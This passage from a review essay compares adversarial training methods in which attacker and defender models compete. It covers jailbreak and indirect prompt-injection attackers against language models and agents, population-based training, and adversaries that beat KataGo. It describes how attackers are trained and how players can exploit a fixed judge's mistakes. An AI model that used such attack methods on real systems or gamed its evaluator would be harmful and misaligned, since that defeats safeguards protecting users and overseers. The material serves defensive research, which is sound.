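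At 7B, the larger adapter worked normally at step 50 but had collapsed by step 100. Its attack success rate was then 100 per cent on WildJailbreak and DAN, and it answered only 3.2 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts. Collapsed adapters typically produced strings of exclamation marks, so the 100 per cent probably reflects how the judge scores nonsense rather than harmful help. La Malfa and colleagues warn that larger models need careful tuning to avoid such failures.

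Their claim that the adapters reduce excessive refusal is less secure because they report two different results for the same test. In one breakdown, the 7B adapter model answered 91.5 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, slightly more than the untrained model. In the main results, it answered 88.4 per cent, slightly less than the shared model.

### Which side of the contest improved?

The adapters' best results are in attack. La Malfa and colleagues set each attacker against the untrained Qwen model of its own size, using a hundred harmful requests, and then ran the cross-play tournament against the rival method's defender. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

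| Attacker | Against untrained model, 3B | Against rival defender, 3B | Against untrained model, 7B | Against rival defender, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 35 | 17 | 24 | 18 |
| Shared model | 18 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

La Malfa and colleagues infer from the tournament that the shared defender is much more permissive, but the tournament alone cannot establish this because the two defenders faced different attackers. Against the same untrained 3B model, the adapter attacker succeeded about twice as often as the shared attacker. The adapter attacker's success rate fell by about half against the shared defender, and the shared attacker's fell by two thirds against the adapter defender. At 7B the rates fell by a quarter and a third, but with a hundred requests per test, either drop could be due to chance. Much of the gap between 17 or 18 per cent and 6 per cent therefore seems to come from stronger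 attackers. Comparing the defenders directly would require running the same attacker against both.

The theory of interference predicts a stronger attacker, but the 3B result also has a simpler cause. According to an analysis by GPT-5.4, which also judged the contests, the shared 3B attacker often failed at the task itself, writing comments on how to improve a prompt instead of writing a prompt. At 7B it usually wrote a coherent attack, but one too short or too direct to hide its purpose. The adapter attackers' prompts were about four times as long as the shared attacker's at 3B and almost three times as long at 7B. At 14B the lengths were nearly equal, averaging 136 and 122 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes).

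Full training can also damage a small model in ways unrelated to playing two roles. On five tests of reasoning and comprehension, the fully trained shared 3B model averaged 67.1 per cent, against 74.5 for the untrained model and 73.8 for the adapter version. Freezing the base model protects these abilities whether or not the roles share an adapter. At 14B, full training did no such damage, and the three averages were within half a point of each other.

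The comparison changes two things at once: whether the roles share parameters, and how much of the model can change during training. A cleaner experiment would train a single adapter to play both roles and compare it with a pair of adapters of the same total size. La Malfa and colleagues did not run this experiment. *Reflections and Fragments* has since applied separate adapters to three larger models and to attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Both roles improved, including on attack goals absent from training.

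### Two complete models

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) used a complete model for each role and updated all the weights of both, so their defender can change as freely as Self-RedTeam's. They object to shared weights for the same reason as La Malfa and colleagues.

Training begins with the attacker alone. Wen and colleagues found that an ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so they first trained the attacker to imitate example rewrites. These came from SorryBench, which contains 440 harmful requests and 8,800 rewritten versions in 20 styles. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote reasoning that might lead from each original to its rewrite. They also included 20,000 harmless requests with rewrites that look suspicious.

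The attacker and defender then take turns learning. For 15 steps the attacker stays frozen while the defender writes four replies to each attack, and training compares each reply's score with the average of the four. For the next 15 steps the defender stays frozen and the attacker learns in the same way from groups of four attacks. The scoring follows Self-RedTeam's: 1 point depends on whether the reply is safe, and half a point on whether the defender was right to refuse.

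Disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B 70.1 per cent of the time before training, 44.2 per cent after Self-RedTeam and 19.8 per cent after MAGIC. At 14B the figures were 58.3, 40.2 and 7.6 per cent. The adapters had lost their advantage at 14B, but that reversal need not mean that sharing is better for large models, given these results.

Some of the gain at 14B came with lower usefulness. MAGIC's defender answered 88.8 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts, while Self-RedTeam's answered 92.4 per cent. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, MAGIC's defender won 31.0 per cent of comparisons and Self-RedTeam's won 42.5 per cent. At 7B the two were nearly equal on AlpacaEval 2, and MAGIC's defender answered more harmless XSTest prompts.

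On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking of MAGIC and Self-RedTeam depends on which of the paper's tables is right. The main results give attack success rates on WildJailbreak of 14.7 per cent for MAGIC and 21.4 per cent for Self-RedTeam, but a later table gives 28.1 per cent for what appears to be the same MAGIC method on the same test.

The choice of judge probably helped MAGIC in the Qwen comparisons. MAGIC was trained on rewards from the classifier Qwen3Guard, which also scored those tests, whereas Self-RedTeam had learned from WildGuard's judgements. Wen and colleagues avoided this overlap when they ran five automated attack methods with GPT-4o as the judge. MAGIC's defender did better against all five at both Qwen sizes, though by a smaller margin than on the fixed prompts. At 7B, the attacks' success rates ranged from 11 to 55 per cent against MAGIC's defender and from 23 to 67 per cent against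 Self-RedTeam's.

### What the moving attacker contributed

Wen and colleagues also trained defenders with parts of their method removed. They did not test a version in which the attacker and defender share parameters, so these experiments test whether a learning attacker helps, not whether separate models do. The table shows the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded against each defender and the percentage of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that each defender answered.

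| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless answered | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts, no attacker | 2.4 | 49.6 | 7.3 | 51.2 |
| Prepared attacker, kept frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 2.8 | 68.0 |
| Learning attacker, no preparation | 8.0 | 87.6 | 4.1 | 84.0 |
| Learning attacker, prepared (full method) | 19.8 | 96.8 | 28.1 | 95.6 |

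The full method is the least resistant to attack in both models and the most willing to answer harmless requests. A defender that has practised only on plain prompts seems to learn to refuse anything elaborate, which stops nearly every attack along with half of the legitimate requests. The prepared attacker supplies harmless prompts that look dangerous, and the defender has to learn to tell them from the real thing. In these experiments, then, the moving attacker mainly made the defender's refusals more accurate. (A shorter table in *MAGIC* gives 12.7 instead of 2.4 per cent for the Qwen model trained without an attacker. That model would then no longer be the most resistant of the four, but the full method would still be the least.)

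The version of MAGIC with an unprepared attacker comes closest to Self-RedTeam with separate models. On Qwen2.5-7B it cut the attack success rate to 8.0 per cent, compared with 44.2 for Self-RedTeam, but it answered fewer of the harmless prompts, 87.6 per cent compared with 98.0. It also did worse on HarmBench's plain harmful requests, with an attack success rate of 18.8 per cent compared with 4.7. The two methods also differ in their judge, their learning algorithm and the order of updates, and Self-RedTeam partly trains by imitating example answers, while MAGIC's defender learns from rewards alone. Using separate models may explain part of the difference in results, but these comparisons don't show how much.

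MAGIC's attacker became more capable with training. With one rewrite per request, it succeeded against an untrained Qwen2.5-7B 58.0 per cent of the time, compared with 37.3 per cent for an untrained attacker. It also did better than the untrained attacker against Llama, Mistral and Gemini models that it had not trained with. But against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded only 9.0 per cent of the time, slightly less than the untrained attacker's 10.5 per cent, because that defender had adapted to the trained attacker's style.

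Wen and colleagues tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, and took the levelling-off of the results as a sign of equilibrium. The results from outside attack methods make that interpretation doubtful. These methods used several tries at each request, so their success rates are not directly comparable with the trained attacker's, but they show that a defender can resist the attacker it trained with and still have many weaknesses that other attacks can exploit.

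### Preparing each side separately

Separate parameters let a developer treat the attacker and defender differently. MAGIC's attacker could learn from thousands of attacks before the contest began without any change to the defender's weights. *Learning to Attack and Defend* takes a similar approach without example attacks. Its attacker first trains against a frozen defender, learning to write single prompts and then to continue an attack over several turns. The defender starts to learn only after that. A developer can also release the defender and keep the attacker private, which is harder when both skills are in the same weights. Training separate models takes more hardware, and Wen and colleagues used four processors for each role. Adapters on a frozen base model avoid much of this increase.

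Using separate models also allows roles beyond attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play and MAGIC all use a fixed classifier to decide who won, so both players can learn to exploit its mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge as well, updating the attacker, defender and judge one at a time in turn.

The defender earns −1 for a reply the evaluator judges harmful, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe answer that offers useful guidance. The attacker earns rewards for succeeding against several models, including the current defender, and for preserving the meaning of the original request. It loses points for prompts that resemble its earlier successes, which discourages it from repeating the same kind of attack.

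Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. After 3,200 steps, the 14B attacker's success rate against a standard Qwen3-8B had risen from 21.8 to 67.8 per cent. After ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14B defender had fallen from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. The defender's scores on four tests of coding, science, mathematics and instruction-following changed by at most one point. These results compare the trained models with untrained ones, so they don't measure how separate parameters perform against shared ones.

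The evaluator's accuracy also rose steadily at all three sizes, on a test set of 3,000 examples. But its training labels come from a vote among other language models, first on whether a reply is safe and then on whether it is useful. If most of those models made the same mistake, the evaluator would learn it, and it would distort both players' rewards.

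## The case for training against a population of past opponents

The defender trains only against the latest version of the attacker in both Self-RedTeam, where the two roles share parameters, and MAGIC, where they don't. Once the attacker stops using an attack, the defender no longer practises against it and may forget how to resist it. The attacker can then bring that attack back. Some researchers think this forgetting matters more than whether the roles share parameters. They keep copies of earlier opponents, or train several opponents at once, so that each learner must do well against a range of strategies.

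### Algorithms that use the record of play

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is the oldest method of this kind. In every round, each player assumes the opponent will choose strategies in the same proportions as in all earlier rounds combined, and plays a best response to that mixture.

Suppose both sides of the two-target game start with A. The attacker switches to B in round 2, because the defender has only ever guarded A. The defender guards A until strikes on B outnumber strikes on A by more than three to one, then switches to B in round 6. In round 8 the attacker returns to A, because B now makes up more than a quarter of the defender's record. The two sides go on switching forever, but their records approach the equilibrium proportions. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the records approach equilibrium in every zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies.

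Double oracle, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, gives each side a short list of strategies and finds the equilibrium of the small game that uses only those lists. It then looks through the full game for each side's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy. If a best response improves on the current payoff, the algorithm adds it to the list and solves the enlarged game. It stops when neither side can improve. In the two-target game this takes three rounds:

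| Round | Attacker's list | Defender's list | Equilibrium of the small game | Strategy added | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strike A | Guard A | Strike A, guard A | Strike B | 1 |
| 2 | Strike A, strike B | Guard A | Strike B, guard A | Guard B | 1 |
| 3 | Strike A, strike B | Guard A, guard B | Strike A with probability 1/4, guard A with probability 3/4 | None | 0 |

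In this example, the lists grow until they contain the whole game, but often they don't need to. If there were a third target, C, worth 0.5, striking it could never earn the attacker more than 0.5, which is less than the 0.75 the attacker already earns from mixing A and B. The algorithm would stop after the same three rounds without adding C to either list, and the result would still be an equilibrium of the larger game.

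Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend double oracle to games with too many strategies to search. Each side's list holds trained policies. The algorithm plays every stored attacker against every stored defender, records the average payoffs in a table, and uses the table to choose a mixture of policies for each side. It then trains a new policy for each side by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture, and adds it to that side's list.

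The developer chooses how to weight the opponents in the mixture. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives ordinary training against the latest version. Weighting all opponents equally gives a form of fictitious play, and weighting them by the equilibrium of the payoff table gives double oracle.

PSRO's guarantees are weaker than double oracle's because reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. The payoff table also grows quickly, reaching 2,500 entries with 50 policies on each side. The solution is a mixture of policies instead of a single model.

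### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used a population on a large scale in 2019. Its league contained several kinds of learner and frozen copies of them saved during training. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to make as strong as possible, trained against themselves and against copies from the whole league, with more games against the opponents that beat them most often. Main exploiters trained only to beat the main agents, while league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the league as a whole. DeepMind periodically reset exploiters to a network trained on human games, which encouraged them to look for new weaknesses.

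An exploiter was useful if it beat a main agent, even with a crude strategy that did not work well in general, because a copy of the exploiter stayed in the league until the main agents learned to counter it. Both players in StarCraft have the same aim, but the main exploiters had a fixed role much like an attacker model's.

### Does a population protect against new opponents?

An agent that beats every member of its population may still lose to an opponent from outside it. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested this in two simple games. Researchers had previously hardened an agent against one trained adversary, but a newly trained adversary could beat it again. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the agent had practised against too few opponents.

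Czempin and Gleave's method, population-based reinforcement learning, trains one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents. The opponents share the same design and goal and differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between improving the opponents against a frozen protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the frozen opponents. The opponents learn side by side and are not stored copies from earlier in training. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the protagonist, so by their count the method takes n + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

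In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. Czempin and Gleave trained protagonists for 25 million steps against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents, then froze them and trained new adversaries against them for up to 50 million steps. The adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents from ordinary self-play. They needed almost twice as many against protagonists trained with 80 opponents, but training those protagonists and their opponents had taken about two billion steps.

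The advantage did not last. With enough training, the new adversaries beat the population-trained agents on average, while their results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave think training an adversary against a self-play agent may be less stable. If so, the self-play agents' late advantage comes from a weakness in the attack, and a better attack might remove it.

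The second game, Simple Push, is asymmetric because the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, while the aggressor has to infer it from the defender's behaviour. Czempin and Gleave found no successful adversary until they added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless symbols. An adversary playing as the defender then received almost twice as much reward against the self-play aggressor as that aggressor's own training partner had. Aggressors trained against a population of opponents resisted new adversaries for at least as many training steps as the aggressors themselves had received. Two opponents were enough, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 did no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows.

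The Simple Push results support the population view fairly directly. The self-play baseline already used separate policies for the two sides, so adding an opponent made the aggressor more robust without changing parameter sharing, although it also added training.

### Training a web agent against every past attacker

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as a web page or email. The paper's method, ARLAS, trains an attacker that adds text to web pages and an agent that must complete a task without leaking the user's private information. Both first learn by imitating larger models' successful runs.

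In each training contest, the agent faces a version of the attacker drawn at random from all earlier ones. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so that it looks for new weaknesses instead of repeating attacks that work only on older versions of the agent. Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum, but both sides lose a point when the agent fails its task without leaking anything, so the attacker gains nothing by making the agent useless.

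Suppose this pairing is used in the two-target game and every new version is an exact best response. The agent guards A as long as more than a quarter of the stored attackers strike A. Each new attacker then strikes B, so the share striking A falls. Once it drops below a quarter, the agent switches to guarding B and the next attacker strikes A. The stored attackers approach the equilibrium mixture, but the newest agent, the one a developer would release, always guards a single target. A language model learns in smaller steps and may randomise, but randomising gains it nothing against a fixed pool of attackers, since some strategy without randomness always does at least as well.

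To test whether the population helped, Wang and colleagues also trained a version in which the agent faced only the latest attacker. They compared both versions with SPAG, an earlier method for adversarial word games, which they adapted to web agents. SPAG also pairs the latest agent with the latest attacker, but uses a different learning rule. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for agents based on Gemma 3 12B. AgentDojo is a separate benchmark with tasks and attacks from outside the training environment.

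| Agent's training | Against the ARLAS attacker | Average over four attackers | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55 | 19 | 6.3 |
| SPAG | 45 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Latest attacker only | 41 | 15 | 6.6 |
| All past attackers (ARLAS) | 34 | 12 | 5.4 |

On web tasks like those used in training, the population made the agent more robust and also produced a much stronger attacker. The ARLAS attacker succeeded against the untrained agent in 55 per cent of episodes, compared with 11 per cent for the attacker from the run without a population, although both attackers had trained only against the latest agent. An agent that retains old defences plausibly forces its attacker to find better attacks.

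Wang and colleagues conclude from AgentDojo that a population is critical to generalisation. The benchmark doesn't support such a strong claim, because SPAG, which doesn't use a population, achieved the same attack success rate as ARLAS.

The final attacker still beat the final Gemma agent in 34 to 37 per cent of episodes. When attacker and agent came from the same stage of training, attack success rose from 22 per cent after the imitation phase to 37 per cent after 15 rounds of reinforcement learning, so the attacker improved faster than the agent. Results for a second model, Qwen3 14B, were less encouraging because the strongest attacker succeeded more often against the fully trained agent (17 per cent of episodes) than against the untrained one (12 per cent).

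### Past opponents for both sides

ARLAS stores only attackers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, store past defenders as well. Their attacker can insert text at several points during one task and revise each attempt after seeing how the defender responded to the last one. Both players start from Qwen3.5-9B, with separate parameters, and the attacker first learns from examples of successful attacks. Automatic checks then decide whether each attack succeeded and whether the defender finished the user's task:

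| Outcome | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds | 1 | −1 |
| Attack fails, task finished | 0.05 | 1 |
| Attack fails, task unfinished | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The attacker receives the 0.05 only if all its insertions follow the required format. The game is general-sum because finishing the task changes the defender's payoff but not the attacker's.

Under these payoffs, a defender does badly if it is either reckless or too cautious. A defender that abandons every task earns −0.2. If carrying on leads to safe completion with probability s and to a successful attack otherwise, the average payoff is s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1. This exceeds −0.2 when s is above 0.4, so the defender then has a reason to continue.

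Zhang and colleagues keep a pool of up to four frozen past versions for each role. They save a candidate every 10 versions and consider changing the pool every 20. One place is reserved for a candidate on probation, which stays there until it has completed at least 32 scored contests in each of seven task areas, such as banking, travel and shopping. The system then ranks candidates by their average reward across the areas and favours the high scorers when it fills the other places. The pool is a small selection of successful opponents, unlike ARLAS's archive of every past attacker, so an old attack can still drop out if the versions that used it score poorly.

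In 40 per cent of the training contests that include an attack, the current attacker meets the current defender and both learn. In another 25 per cent, a past attacker meets the current defender, and in a further 25 per cent, the current attacker meets a past defender. Only the current player learns from these two kinds of contest. In the remaining 10 per cent, the defender faces attacks from fixed templates.

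Zhang and colleagues tested the pools by training versions with past opponents on one side, both sides or neither. They ran each version once and tested the defenders on 1,187 attacked tasks. Safe completion means the defender finished the task and the attack failed. The last column gives each attacker's success rate against the untrained model, counting only runs in which the attacker had a chance to insert text.

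| Past opponents in training | Safe completion, % | Attack success, % | Attacker against untrained model, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.73 | 28.48 | 57.40 |
| Past attackers, for the defender | 52.15 | 27.97 | 58.20 |
| Past defenders, for the attacker | 52.65 | 27.55 | 63.10 |
| Both | 54.09 | 26.37 | 65.65 |

The results fall in the order the population view predicts, but the differences are small. Using both pools added 28 safe completions out of 1,187, while using only past attackers, as ARLAS does, added five. Another training run with a different random seed could easily change the results by that much, so Zhang and colleagues call the differences descriptive.

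The attackers improved more clearly, gaining about eight percentage points with both pools. Past defenders seem to have helped the defender indirectly by giving it a stronger attacker to train against. The defender in that version learned from only half of the attacked contests, yet it did slightly better than the one that learned from all of them. Because the amounts of training were unequal, the experiment also does not isolate the effect of the pools.

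### Learning from stronger models under attack

After reinforcement learning, 25.78 per cent of adaptive attacks on the defender still succeeded, averaged over three evaluations. Zhang and colleagues then froze the stored attackers and used them to attack two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept the runs in which the stronger model finished the task safely, added some successful runs without attacks, and trained the defender to imitate the resulting 5,760 examples. Attack success fell to 0.22 per cent, and safe completion rose from 54.84 to 76.24 per cent.

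Most of the final gain on this test therefore came from imitation. Attacks succeeded 41.31 per cent of the time against the untrained model and 31.03 per cent of the time against a defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed templates. Training against a learning attacker without past opponents brought the rate to 28.14 per cent, and adding past opponents on both sides brought it to 25.78 per cent.

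The population may still have helped by supplying difficult situations in which the stronger models could demonstrate how to respond. To examine this, Zhang and colleagues varied the defender's starting point and the attacks used to collect examples, while keeping the teachers and the number of examples the same. The table gives attack success rates, with safe completion in brackets, both in per cent.

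| Defender's starting point | Examples under fixed attacks | Examples under stored attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 15.00 (58.97) | 5.98 (66.98) |
| After reinforcement learning | 9.01 (65.04) | 0.25 (75.40) |

Both parts helped, but the comparison was between stored attackers and fixed templates, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from having several attackers and how much from having one that had learned. The test attacker also came from the same training process as the stored attackers, which favours defenders trained on examples collected with those attackers.

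Zhang and colleagues then tested the final defender against four stored attackers, each of which made two attempts at every task. At least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 4.97 per cent of tasks. They also froze the defender and continued to train an attacker against it. This attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59 per cent among runs that reached an insertion point. Continued training is a more demanding test than replaying old attacks, but an attacker that almost never wins gets little information about how to improve, so its failure is weak evidence that no better attack exists.

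Imitation had nearly eliminated successful attacks by the attackers from CoER's own training, but it helped much less against an outside attacker. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks on agents, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write the attacks and allowed it one revision after a failure. It succeeded in 37.4 per cent of cases against the untrained model and 15.8 per cent against the defender after reinforcement learning. Imitation lowered this only to 14.1 per cent, from 150 successes to 134 in 949 cases. Most of the protection on this test therefore came from the reinforcement learning contest between attacker and defender. Imitation still raised safe completion from 70.4 to 77.1 per cent, largely by helping the defender finish more tasks.

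Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker and defender share a base model and that different kinds of attacker might expose other weaknesses. Their pools contain past versions of one attacker, which may all fail to find the same attacks.

### A population of defenders for one attacker

GPT-Red's varied population of defenders is meant mainly to improve the attacker. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues found that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders already robust to different kinds of attack was especially helpful. The final run included OpenAI's past models up to GPT-5.5.

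Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders to check whether the variety made it more adaptable. They then tried each successful attack on the other eight defenders. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had learned to find weaknesses specific to each defender. In a separate experiment, they tested attackers and defenders from different stages of one training run against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking defenders from every stage, so the attacker seems to have kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones.

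GPT-Red also did well in scenarios outside its training. Wallace and colleagues tested it against GPT-5.1 in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, and it found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios. Human participants had succeeded in 13 per cent.

OpenAI then used the finished GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attack is part of the conversation itself, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was less resistant to indirect injections. Wallace and colleagues had trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing, along with some whole datasets and one type of task. On these tests the model resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of attacks, although scoring errors make some of these figures too low. GPT-Red had also trained less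 on images, attacks spread over several turns, and attempts to obtain forbidden content, so its defenders had less practice against those.

These results show that the whole system works well, but not how much the range of defenders contributed. Wallace and colleagues give no robustness figures for GPT-5.6 trained with a single-defender version of GPT-Red.

### Collecting the attacks in advance

RETA, from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (Zhang et al., 2026), generates attacks against a frozen starting model and only then trains the defender by reinforcement learning, so the attacker and defender do not keep adapting to each other. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses a similar design, in which an attacker learns against the original agent and supplies injections for the agent's later training. Its developers use a trained attacker because searching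 for a new attack on every task would take too many resources to produce thousands of examples.

Collecting attacks in advance is simpler, and it avoids the instability of training two models against each other. But the attacks fit the weaknesses of the starting model. In the two-target game, attacks collected against a defender who always guards A would all be strikes on B. A defender trained only on those would guard B, and a new attacker could then earn 3 instead of 1 by striking A. A varied collection reduces this risk, but it cannot include attacks that exploit weaknesses the defender develops during its own training.

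The population methods used for GPT-5.6 and CoER resemble RETA in their final stage, where the defender learns from attackers that have stopped changing. But their attackers have already trained against many or successive defenders, while RETA's attacks come from a search against one defender.

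## The case that the attacker keeps the advantage

Once a developer stops training a defender and releases it, anyone who can query it can train a new attacker against a fixed target. Some researchers think this favours the attacker so strongly that a new one can beat a hardened defender with a fraction of the compute used to train the defender. Their main evidence comes from the board game Go, where programs far stronger than any human have kept losing to opponents that play badly.

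### Beating a champion without playing well

KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learned mainly by shared-policy self-play, with one network playing both colours. Before each move it searches ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. By one estimate, its December 2023 network needs only 64 visits per move to outplay the best humans.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported adversaries that won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversaries lost to amateurs. They beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudges. In the "cyclic" attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones. The adversary surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the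 small group first, as an amateur would, but it responds too late.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether KataGo could learn to resist such attacks. They trained their adversaries by the same method, victim-play, in which the adversary plays against a frozen copy of the victim and learns only from its own moves. When the adversary searches ahead, it runs the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, but it doesn't need access to the network's weights. The victim barely searches at first, and its search visits typically double each time the adversary reaches a win rate of about 75 per cent. The adversary's network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 47 million for the original victim.

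By then KataGo's developer, David Wu, had tried a remedy. From December 2022, he had KataGo begin a small share of its self-play games from positions based on the cyclic attack. A year later the program no longer lost to the original adversary, but Tseng and colleagues trained two new ones that beat it, one with another cyclic attack and the other by exploiting an unrelated mistake in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

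Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. Against the May 2024 network, the new cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65 to 3 per cent, and the other adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91 per cent to zero. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic adversary further against the same network, and it won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. Wu's changes had largely stopped the attacks he knew about but had not removed the underlying weakness.

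### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also ran the contest themselves, starting from the KataGo network of June 2022 and the original adversary. In each round the victim trained first, playing 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The adversary then trained against the frozen new victim. The victim's training data still included games from every earlier round, so it kept training against past attacks, much as in the population methods.

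The table gives the compute used in each round in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 processor running for a day. The last column shows the most search the adversary faced in training.

| Round | Victim's training, GPU-days | Adversary's training, GPU-days | Most victim visits in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
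| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of games against the ninth victim when the victim used 65,536 visits, 128 times as many as the adversary had faced in training. Tseng and colleagues calculate that the adversary's total training compute was 26 per cent of the victim's.

They then trained two new adversaries without access to the victims from rounds 1 to 8. One won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute. Although it started from an early adversary that did not yet use the cyclic attack, it found a version of that attack.

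The results at several levels of search show how far each attack carries:

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's compute, % of victim's | Wins at 512 visits, % | Wins at 4,096 visits, % | Wins at 65,536 visits, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original | 10 | – | 97 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 13 | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9 | – | 75 | 56 |
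| Ninth victim | Ninth adversary | 26 | – | 59 | 42 |
| Ninth victim | First fresh adversary | 5 | 81 | 4 | – |
| Ninth victim | Second fresh adversary | 9 | 91 | 5 | – |

If a coin toss decides who plays which colour, each side can guarantee an even chance at equilibrium, so only a win rate above 50 per cent proves that the victim is exploitable in the sense defined earlier. The ninth adversary passes that mark at 4,096 visits but not at 65,536, where it wins 42 per cent of games. That rate is still remarkable, because Tseng and colleagues describe the adversaries' play as weak and degenerate, and a sound player with that much search should almost never lose to them.

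### Steady progress in cross-play

Tseng and colleagues played all the adversaries against all the victims. With at least 16 visits, each victim usually beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Each adversary generally beat the victims from earlier rounds, and most also beat the victim they had trained against. If the two sides were cycling, old attacks would have started working again. They did not, and both sides seemed to improve steadily.

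A simple model produces the same pattern even though the defender gets no safer. Suppose an attack has a hundred variants, and a victim must learn to block each one separately. In each round, the victim blocks the variant the latest adversary used, and the adversary switches to one that is still open. Every victim beats all earlier adversaries, because it has blocked their variants. Every adversary beats its own victim and all earlier victims, because none of them has blocked the new variant. After nine rounds, 91 variants remain open, so a best-responding attacker wins every game against the ninth victim, as it did against the first.

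Cross-play can therefore show that both sides are improving without showing how many weaknesses remain. The same limit applies to the cross-play tests of GPT-Red and its defenders.

The Go results also show how a weak attacker can make a defender look safe. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own victims at 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary beat every victim from the earlier rounds, even when they used a lot of search. A developer who stopped after round 8 might have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked. Tseng and colleagues think the three weak adversaries probably got stuck refining the first attack that partly worked. Two of them had also trained only briefly.

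### How cheap was the attack?

The 26 per cent figure compares two running totals that overlap. The ninth victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days consists of 21,681 for KataGo's original training, only 282 for the victim's own training over the nine rounds, and about 6,330 for training the adversaries it practised against, including the original one. The ninth adversary's total of 7,337 GPU-days consists of the same 6,330 plus 1,005 for its final round.

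Hardening the victim took about 4,390 GPU-days, roughly three times the 1,401 GPU-days used to train the first fresh adversary. Most of the hardening compute went to training the adversaries from rounds 1 to 8, which the victim needed for its own training. The victim's training over all nine rounds used about a fifth as much compute as the fresh adversary's.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. The 1,401 GPU-days matter to an attacker deciding whether to target a released program, while a developer who already has a new attack to defend against needs to know how much compute a patch takes, which was between 8 and 85 GPU-days per round. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that the compute needed to find new attacks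 limited how many rounds they could run.

### Why the defence did not hold

One possible cause is that the victim trained against too narrow a range of attacks. Each of the nine adversaries started from the one before, and all of them used cyclic attacks that varied mainly in the size, shape and position of the groups. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attack algorithms that need less compute, so that a victim can train against many more adversaries. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, which they did not test.

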